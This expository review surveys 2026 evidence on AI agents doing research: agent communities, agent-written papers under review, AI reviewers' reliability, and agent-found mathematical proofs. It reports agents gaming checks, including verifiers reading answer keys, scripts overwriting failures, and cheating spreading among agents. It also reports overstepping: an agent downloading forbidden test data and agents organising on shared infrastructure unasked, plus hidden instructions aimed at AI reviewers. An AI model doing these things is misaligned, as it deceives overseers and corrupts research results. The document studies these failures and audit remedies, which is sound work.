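How much these differences matter for automating AI research depends on what AI research mostly consists of. The speedrun is the more relevant test if companies make most of their progress by improving results on known measures, while the shadow evaluations are more relevant if companies depend on choosing new questions and recognising dead ends. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of each kind.

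### Human and automated graders

Nam and colleagues also report that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored ScientistTwo's papers higher on average than accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. Kirgis and colleagues used the same system and found it the most lenient of the review tools available to their agents. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected, and both agents cited these recommendations in their final reports.

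ScientistTwo also revises each paper until simulated reviewers are satisfied, so its papers may suit AI reviewers better than human ones. This effect can be large. Selected papers from Weng and colleagues' paper-writing model beat accepted papers in simulated review but did much worse with human experts. The simulated reviewers' leniency doesn't affect ScientistTwo's benchmark gains, which come from running code, but showing that its papers are good enough to publish requires human graders.

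Human graders also have weaknesses, especially when they judge untested ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had 49 researchers and a language model write proposals on the same topics in language processing. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

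Those machine ideas were the best of 4,000, of which only about 5% were not duplicates. The reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can propose.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then randomly assigned human and machine ideas to 43 researchers to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores for the machine ideas fell much further than those for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The reviewers of the original proposals had apparently rated highly ideas whose weaknesses only showed up in experiments.

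Low agreement among experts is also a problem for TASTE, a 2026 benchmark of research judgment. If experts disagree about which of two projects is better, a model's choice can differ from one expert's without being wrong.

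## Agent research communities observed at work

In most comparisons with human researchers, an agent gets one question and a deadline. In 2026, several groups instead let large populations of agents do research together for weeks and recorded what they did. These records can show whether agents correct their mistakes in public or concentrate on the same topics. They are weaker evidence about what causes such behavior, because the laboratories in a community usually differed in several ways at once.

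### Twelve weeks on a shared server

The largest of these records comes from *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers. Schmidgall had earlier tried a smaller shared server in *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025).

From mid-August to November 2026, a community of 936 agents from 35 laboratories posted its work on a preprint server that the organisers had built for it. The community started with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People ran the laboratories but were supposed to provide only the hardware, budgets and research topics, leaving the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that about two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

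The agents wrote 936 studies, an average of one each, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had opened themselves. Their topics ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Blizovsky (2026; *936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months*, in Hebrew). Most of the experiments trained or examined open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each study came with its code and raw data. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from.

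### Corrections and negative results

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, though the organisers had not required this. They made 32 corrections in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Other agents checked headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

Those audits make invented or miscopied numbers unlikely in the claims they covered, but they can't show that an experiment measured the right thing. Agents once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An audit of the saved files would have reproduced that graph.

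Only 22.6% of the agents' studies, or about 212, found support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Reporting a negative result is different from looking for one, however. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an effect does not exist.

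The low success rate could also come from weak experiments. Suppose each study ran one statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the tests had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a success rate of 22.6% would mean that about 23% of the hypotheses were true. If they had only a 30% chance, the same success rate would mean that about 70% were true and that the agents missed most of them.

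Of the 552 abstracts in which agents reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Giving equal credit to negative results therefore solves only part of the problem, because readers also need to know how large an effect each experiment could have detected.

### An agent-run journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with an agent as editor and a panel of agents as referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each submission.

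The panel stopped work when the journal temporarily ran out of credit, so the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, the editor found a serious problem in each. One study's verifier looked up the answer key. Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. The paper had reported 91.7% accuracy. Without the leak, accuracy fell to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

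Two tests in the community then measured how useful the text-only referees were. In the first, referees read 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. In the second, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the authors had deposited.

| Test | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts in which referees caught the flaw | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Corrected drafts in which they raised the same objection | 10 of 16 | 63% |
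| Major criticisms that overturned the main conclusion | 77 of 156 | 49% |
| Minor criticisms that overturned the main conclusion | 24 of 120 | 20% |

The referees caught 11 of 16 flaws, but they also objected to 10 of the 16 corrected drafts, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were flawed, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a particular draft was flawed only from 50% to 52%. The editor wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". With only 16 drafts of each kind, the true difference in objection rates could be larger.

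The referees' criticisms were more useful as suggestions for tests. When tested, about half of the major ones overturned a study's main conclusion. But the referees couldn't reliably judge which criticisms mattered, since they had labelled 24 of the 101 fatal ones as minor. Several criticisms could apply to the same study, so these figures don't mean that half of the studies were wrong. The figures also depend on how well each script captured the referee's point.

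The journal also flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. That figure may overstate the problem if the flags came from referees who objected to honest and dishonest drafts alike.

### More evidence on reading and checking

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among agents that worked alone. Three coding agents each wrote 39 computer science papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the paper, scored them first. Then the coding agents reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and people compared the reported results and settings with the files.

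| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that didn't match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

Reviewers who saw only the text rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, which scored 5.42. When reviewers could also see the code, Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The two sets of scores came from different reviewers, so part of the drop may reflect harsher grading. But Codex, which had by far the fewest mismatches, also lost the fewest points, as one would expect if seeing the code lowered the scores. All three models now have successors, so the mismatch rates may be out of date.

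Good presentation may explain part of the text-only scores. Codex's papers on topics that needed GPUs scored 0.61 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the text, but slightly lower when the code was also available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in well-known fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments there are harder to carry out correctly.

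Like the agent journal's referees, text-only reviewers of human papers objected often without reliably finding the real problem. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, asked four language models to review 200 articles from leading journals. Of the 800 reviews, 76% recommended major revision or rejection, although every article had already passed the journal's review. Hamroun then planted one serious flaw in each article, and the models found between 17% and 60.5% of these flaws.

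More reviewers would help only if they made different mistakes. Many of the agents on alphaXiv's server ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes another agent-run publication, MoltJournal, which tries to avoid this by choosing reviewers from different model families where possible. Agents must also write reviews that an editor considers adequate before they can publish there. These rules could make the reviewers more varied and more careful, but reviewers who saw only the text would still have to trust the author's description of the experiment.

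### How the studies compared with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 agent studies with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models read the full texts without the authors' names and scored them on a ten-point scale.

| Criterion | Agents' score minus humans' score |
|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
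| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) overgeneralized when it reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. The other 34 laboratories scored slightly lower than the human preprints, though the difference was not statistically significant. A replication starts with a defined question and a known method, so it can be rigorous without being new. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the first laboratory's procedure than for agent communities in general.

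The choice of judges adds further doubt. The Gemini judges gave the agents their largest advantage for matching claims to evidence, even though most of the agents' null-result abstracts claimed more than the evidence allowed. Human preprints may overclaim even more, but the judges may also have rewarded cautious wording, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not. The judges also saw only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the community tested separately failed a basic test with scrambled words.

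The small difference in novelty, 0.39 points, is also hard to interpret. Evans found that automated judges agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings of ideas. AI reviewers can also understate real differences. On 200 papers submitted to ICLR, human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's gap was only 0.25 points. If the Gemini judges compressed scores in the same way, the 0.39-point difference could be substantial.

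A second comparison doesn't rely on scores. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on this subject with 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026.

| Share of papers | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
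| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method tested | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem, using a test environment that the agents had built themselves. When people had asked the same question, they turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use, but the agents did not.

This comparison favours the humans, because conferences select for novelty and nobody had selected the agent studies. As a rough calculation, a conference that accepted about 32% of the agent studies, as ICLR does of its submissions, would take 40 of the 125. Even if it chose perfectly, only about 62% of those 40 could introduce something new, and about 34% could beat the strongest existing method. A conference that accepted only 20% could fill every place with studies that introduced something new, but still only about 55% could beat the strongest method. Selection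 could therefore explain much of the gap in novelty but probably not all of the gap in performance.

The community's rules may explain some of the rest. Its agents got full credit for negative results, whereas human researchers who want a conference paper have a strong reason to keep going until something works. The agents might have proposed more new methods under different incentives, but Ahmad and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the limits of the models.

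### Crowding around the same ideas

The agents cited one another, but their chains of citations were not longer than random citation would produce. This suggests they seldom built long lines of work on earlier findings. They did follow one another in choosing what to work on. In the study's controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

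Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, measured how seeing other agents' choices affects what an agent chooses to read. A thousand agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, saw the titles and abstracts of 114 economics articles and picked those they would read in full. The agents were split into ten communities of 100, and those in each community chose one after another. In five communities, each agent could see how many earlier agents had chosen each article, while in the other five they could not.

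Agents that saw the earlier choices picked 14.3 articles on average, compared with 17.3 for agents that did not. Their five communities together chose 73 of the 114 articles at least once, while the independent communities chose 90. In a typical community, about 13 articles received four fifths of the choices when the counts were visible, compared with about 23 when they were not.

The counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared, since the articles' overall popularity followed nearly the same order in both conditions. But chance also affected which articles agents chose. In a second experiment, Chupilkin credited randomly selected articles with five choices before the first agent arrived. Agents chose those articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for articles without a head start. The task was simpler than real research, because agents gave up nothing by choosing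 an article and never had to read it. The result still shows that a visible count can direct attention for reasons unrelated to an article's merit.

Hiding the counts would not remove all the crowding, since 500 agents left 24 of the articles unchosen even without them. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) found the same tendency in research ideas from systems that did not communicate with one another. They collected 219,655 ideas from five systems, including versions of The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, each paired with five language models. Every run started from five related papers and instructions to produce something new.

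Tang and Yang converted each idea into a vector and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for machine ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. Using different models for different ideas raised it only to 0.570. The pattern held in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics.

The machine ideas also stayed closer to the five starting papers (average distance 0.322) than did later human papers that cited at least one of the five (0.410). This second comparison is less fair because the agents were given all five papers. Like other similarity scores, these distances also mainly reflect a text's subject.

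Agents can copy bad methods as well as popular topics. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. After one agent discovered how to cheat, cheating spread through the group, although about a quarter of the agents objected.

### Research City and other communities

Research City has about ten times as many agents as alphaXiv's community, but its size is a poor guide to how many ideas it has tested. The ten thousand figure counts every agent that has ever done research there, and most worked in groups under a principal investigator. Asaria and colleagues report that the laboratories submitted about 150 proposals over several calls and that a few tens won grants. No human intervened between the opening of a call and the first project reports.

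The community's main result is an estimated compute saving of about 30% from growing a language model out of a smaller one. The laboratory that reported it inferred the saving from a curve relating compute to perplexity in models trained from scratch, so an error in the curve would change the estimate.

The measured perplexity advantage was also more than twice that in the earlier Research City paper, although the later experiment's stricter accounting would normally reduce it. The rebuilt training data could explain the difference. The laboratories that tested the claim never exchanged messages and still disagree about it. Their papers have had no outside review, but the mayor has opened another call to settle the matter.

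Research City's agents also reported failures. One laboratory found that widening a model late in training made it unusable. Another tried two remedies for a demographic bias and reported that neither worked. A third acknowledged in its paper that the measurement contradicted a numerical prediction it had made in its proposal.

Asaria and colleagues also gave one group a task it was likely to fail. They asked it to prove tighter bounds on the Ramsey number R(5,5), with proofs simple enough to check by hand. This number is the smallest number of people that guarantees five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. The best known bounds have come only from computer searches. The group found no such proof and didn't fabricate one. It reported the tightest bounds it could verify and explained where each method by hand stopped working.

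The separation between laboratories sometimes failed. They all ran experiments on the same computing system, and in one project an agent listed the jobs there, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The rules separated the laboratories' identities but did not cover the shared system. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests also used shared infrastructure to organise without being asked. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* includes this incident among three prominent recent failures involving groups of agents.

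It is even harder to draw findings from the activity in other communities. Agent4Science, the University of Chicago's social network for agents, had about 40,000 comments from more than 150 agents, according to Claw Times, which attributes the figures to *Nature*. The UChicago Data Science Institute expects agents to learn from one another quickly there, but the number of comments doesn't measure learning.

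Besides their theoretical work, Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth field, but nobody had yet carried out the experiments. The two researchers published the agents' unedited output and invited others to repeat the exercise in their own fields.

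## Agent-written papers under peer review

Yamada and colleagues call peer review perhaps the fairest test of an AI scientist agent, because reviewers hold its papers to the same standards as human work. But reviewers often judge the text without checking the code, and they don't know how many failed attempts came before the paper.

### The AI Scientist's workshop trial

In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop on ideas in deep learning that had not worked as hoped. The conference leaders and workshop organisers had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written some of the 43 papers, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew all three papers,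 as they had promised to do whatever the outcome. *Nature* published their account in March 2026.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three average papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system could write a passable workshop paper, but not that its papers were usually as good as the human ones. The researchers also reviewed the three papers themselves and found that none met the main conference's standard.

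The successful paper tested a way to help a neural network handle new arithmetic expressions, and reported that it didn't work. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set, which makes the test scores unreliable. Such an overlap is hard to spot without reading the code. The paper also credited the wrong researchers with inventing the type of network it used. The workshop reviewers mainly asked for a clearer justification of the idea and broader tests.

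### Do the papers improve with better models?

Yamada and colleagues also report that the system's papers improve with newer models and more computing. Their evidence comes from the Automated Reviewer, which has some skill at matching ICLR's decisions, but not much. When they compared the two, its balanced accuracy was 69% on older papers and 66% on papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training. Rejecting every paper would score 50% on that measure. The reviewer's plain accuracy on the older papers was 65%, no better than rejecting all of them. It also accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that ICLR had rejected.

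The release date of the underlying model explained about half of the variation in the papers' scores. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. Some of this improvement is probably real, since newer models write better code, but a lenient reviewer may also reward better prose. In one paper by the first version, an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". It also named the wrong graphics chip because the agent had guessed. Yamada and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer caught only some of that paper's real shortcomings.

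### A conference for agents

The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI system as first author. The organisers' paper, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, reports 315 submissions, while the Science News article *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports 314. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete, and three language models reviewed the other 253. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 went to a human expert, who didn't see the machine reviews. The organisers then accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

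The three models had the same instructions but applied very different standards:

| Reviewer | Average score for all papers | Average difference from the human expert's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results. The models caught some real errors, such as a number in the text that contradicted a table. But the human experts read only papers that the models had rated highly, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected.

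Authors had to report how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages. People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental design, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. Papers in which AI reportedly did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. The organisers suggest that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but the evidence for this is weak. By a rough calculation, the conference accepted about 12% of the almost fully automated papers and 21% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few papers. Papers in which AI did at least half of the work at every stage made up nearly equal shares of submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%).

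Human reviewers were less impressed by the papers' research questions than by their technical work. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She added that the agents' technical skill could "mask poor scientific judgment". However, one of the three top papers developed from an idea that ChatGPT had proposed.

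The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the complete submissions. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

### Why one acceptance is weak evidence

Human reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. Yamada and colleagues took their human benchmark from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers, about 10% of submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 17% of those the other rejected. A 2014 NeurIPS experiment also found that many decisions depended on which committee read the paper.

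This inconsistency matters more for agents because they can write many papers. Suppose each paper that one committee would reject has an independent 17% chance of being accepted by another. An agent that submitted ten such papers would have an 84% chance of getting at least one accepted. Anyone who heard only about the accepted paper would overestimate the system.

Public accounts often leave out the number of attempts or mention it only in passing. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that the developers of one system tried about ten ideas to find one that worked, and cites a project in which only 21 of about 5,000 ideas led to real innovations. In the workshop trial, people picked the most promising outputs of The AI Scientist at each stage. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher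 total cost. That is true, but readers need to know how many others to judge how reliable the system is.

### Three failures behind one accepted paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four machine-learning projects attempted with a system of six agents built at the research group Lossfunk. Three failed during the experiments or when the results came in. The fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science accepted. It found that a proposed method for detecting attempts to bypass a language model's safety training was unreliable. A human expert and two of the AI reviewers gave the paper 4 out of 6. The third AI reviewer gave it 6 and found no significant weakness.

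Trehan and Chopra identify six kinds of failure:

- Bias towards training data: agents used outdated software that was common in their training data, even when told to search for the latest version.
- Implementation drift: when a long training run hit a time limit after 1% of its steps, an agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one.
- Loss of memory and context: agents forgot earlier decisions and settings as a project grew.
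- Overexcitement: they declared success despite obvious failures and exaggerated the importance of their findings.
- Too little knowledge of the field: one project went on to test its hypothesis although the baseline performed 95% below established results.
- Weak scientific taste: agents didn't notice basic flaws in an experiment's design, such as relying on a single random starting point.

Even the accepted project had produced faulty output that the system did not detect until a person intervened. People also helped edit the paper, partly to tone down its claims, although the conference form listed AI's share of the writing as 95% or more. Such a form can show who wrote most of the text without showing the human decisions that saved the project.

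Four projects are too few to show how common each failure is, and the models date from 2025. Trehan and Chopra also didn't test their remedies separately. Their report is still more informative than the acceptance alone, because it shows where the system needed help.

### A study that reports every run

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, published the papers from all five runs in a series. A person asked the agent only for research on societal problems that could be studied with open data. The agent chose the question, ran the study on a laptop and wrote the paper. A second model criticised its candidate questions, and a third re-ran the finished study and reviewed it.

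All five runs produced a revised paper without human advice about the research. The reviewing agent reproduced the numbers in every first draft, so its most serious objections were to how the drafts interpreted them. One draft reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands, but scrambled data had changed the results by about as much. The writing agent had set a rule for this situation in advance, then ignored it in the abstract. It withdrew the claim after the review.

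Two other AI models then reviewed the final papers. Their average scores were 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with low marks for novelty. They rated most of the papers at or near workshop level, and neither clearly recommended any for the main track of a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. No human experts had yet evaluated the papers.

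The series followed 13 development runs, and Fujimura discloses that the first of the five was a pilot, added to the count after three later results were known. Five completed papers out of five also can't be compared directly with Lossfunk's one out of four, because Fujimura's agents used newer models and chose questions partly for feasibility, while people picked the Lossfunk projects. The study does suggest that finishing a paper is no longer the main difficulty for current agents, at least when they can choose a manageable question.

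### Reviewing the text and auditing the work

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a text-only review predicts acceptance, by classifying the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's comments on their 200 ICLR papers as favourable or unfavourable. The comments were favourable for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, and a favourable review would raise the probability that a paper was accepted to only 41%.

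AI reviewers can also give the same paper different scores on repeated attempts. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports a University of Auckland study with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict test, since a single different score counts as a failure, and human reviewers would probably do badly on it too. But the variation means an author could resubmit a paper to an AI reviewer until the score improved.

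Access to the full record of the work makes a larger difference. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, so that a separate audit agent can trace a claim back to its code and data. The team took 50 claims from a project on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. The audit agent's F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.965 out of 1 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so without the record the agent probably missed most of the errors.

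Audit agents also helped people find errors. Eight participants had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had an audit agent and the research record found 3.5. The groups were very small, and the planted errors suited the method because each contradicted the record. A mistake that appeared in both the record and the paper would be harder to find. Queen and colleagues say their test of the auditor doesn't measure whether the science is correct.

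A real protein project gives better evidence that audits are useful. An audit agent discovered that the research agent had downloaded the test data, although its instructions forbade this. A reviewer who saw only the final scores could not have known about the download. The team returned to an earlier saved state, tightened the restrictions and reran the later work.

### The load on conferences

Conferences were struggling with the number of submissions before fully automated papers became common. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Hiemstra (2026) gives an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027. Nobody knows how many of these papers agents wrote, and people using AI to write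 faster could explain much of the growth.

Agents could produce many more papers for reviewers to read, at little cost. The 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues studied cost about $9 each to produce. None met the standard of a leading conference, but reviewers would have had to read them to find that out.

Some authors already submit papers without checking them. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions with passages that describe the results as placeholders or leave them blank. Shah also found similar preprints, including one whose abstract reports a 100% success rate from a table labelled "Planning scenario, not measured results". Shah cautions that these statements don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. The search could find only papers whose text disclosed the problem, so it is weak evidence of how common invented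 results are.

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately flood a conference with worthless papers to create more places for real ones. This could work because many AI conferences accept a nearly constant share of submissions. For example, a conference that accepts 25% of 10,000 papers has 2,500 places. If someone adds 2,000 worthless papers and the rate stays the same, the conference has 3,000 places, and the original papers' chance of acceptance rises to 30%. Organisers could prevent this by fixing the number of places or by removing hopeless papers before calculating the rate.

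### Proposed remedies

One response is to use AI reviewers as well. AAAI tried this for its 2026 conference, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system wrote a clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. Their preference doesn't show that AI reviews would lead to better decisions, and agents could learn to write papers that suit the AI reviewers. Hiemstra rejects AI reviewing and suggests that conferences invite their speakers instead. That would save reviewing time but could make it harder for unknown researchers to be heard.

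A ban on AI in peer review is difficult to enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the ICML conference in which some reviewers could use language models in limited ways and others could not use them at all. Scores and decisions were almost the same under both policies. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, so the experiment measured the effect of the rule better than the effect of AI assistance.

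Disclosure rules also depend on honesty. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' policies on AI have not produced reliable disclosure or reduced AI-assisted writing. Separate venues for agents' work have the same weakness, since an author who wants the prestige of an ordinary conference can hide the agent's role. At one such venue, described in *AiraXiv* (2026), 31.7% of 82 AI-generated papers and 50% of 32 human-written ones were successful. The lower rate for AI papers doesn't show that the reviewers chose the right papers, though AiraXiv's developers take it as a sign that the platform filters for quality.

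A more direct remedy is to require checkable evidence. Ding and colleagues propose a checklist that covers random seeds, execution logs, novelty checks and how the authors selected their results. Agents can record most of this automatically, but the rules would burden human authors more, and reviewers would need time and computing power to use the records. A dishonest author could also leave failed runs out of the log. Registering the planned number of runs in advance, as Fujimura did, makes such omissions harder to hide, although an author could still run the whole series privately first.

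## Discoveries in mathematics and in the laboratory

Proof checkers and experiments test a result directly, whereas a reviewer can be convinced by a paper whose result is false. The best-known discoveries by AI systems include theorems that a computer has checked step by step and medical proposals that people have tested on cells or proteins, and the evidence for the theorems is much stronger.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

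The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In suitable units, for a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths out the motion. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a motion that starts smoothly can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

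On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth force. In the construction, a vortex spirals inward, stretches into a long thread and speeds up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. Mathematicians can write down a motion that blows up and use the equations to calculate the force it needs, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's construction, the terms that grow without limit cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

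Two of the official problem's four versions ask for a proof that a fluid without an outside force always moves smoothly. The other two, which OpenAI settled, ask for an example of blowup and allow an outside force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) objects that the version with a force is less interesting and probably much easier than the one without. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blowup without a force. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily and followed a route that experts had expected to work. They numerically built an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

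### How 10,000 agents found the proof

OpenAI began work on 1 September, using an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its staff gave all the open Millennium problems, and some easier problems, to separate groups of agents. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth and others tried to disprove it.

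One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that solutions to these equations can blow up without an outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and share them with the others. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

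The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the agents inside that group divided the problem. On Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, the agents spent most of their effort on their own reasoning and calculations.

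### What people supplied, and who deserves credit

The main strategy came from earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had shown how to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the combined layers needed a force too rough for the Millennium problem. OpenAI's agents found a way to keep the force smooth. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone but says its strategy is closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng.

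Buckmaster and Alpöge had been extending the same strategy with the help of several language models, including OpenAI's. In mid-August they proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and they published the proof the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI accepts that they proved this first. It also says it started its own project after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to their work.

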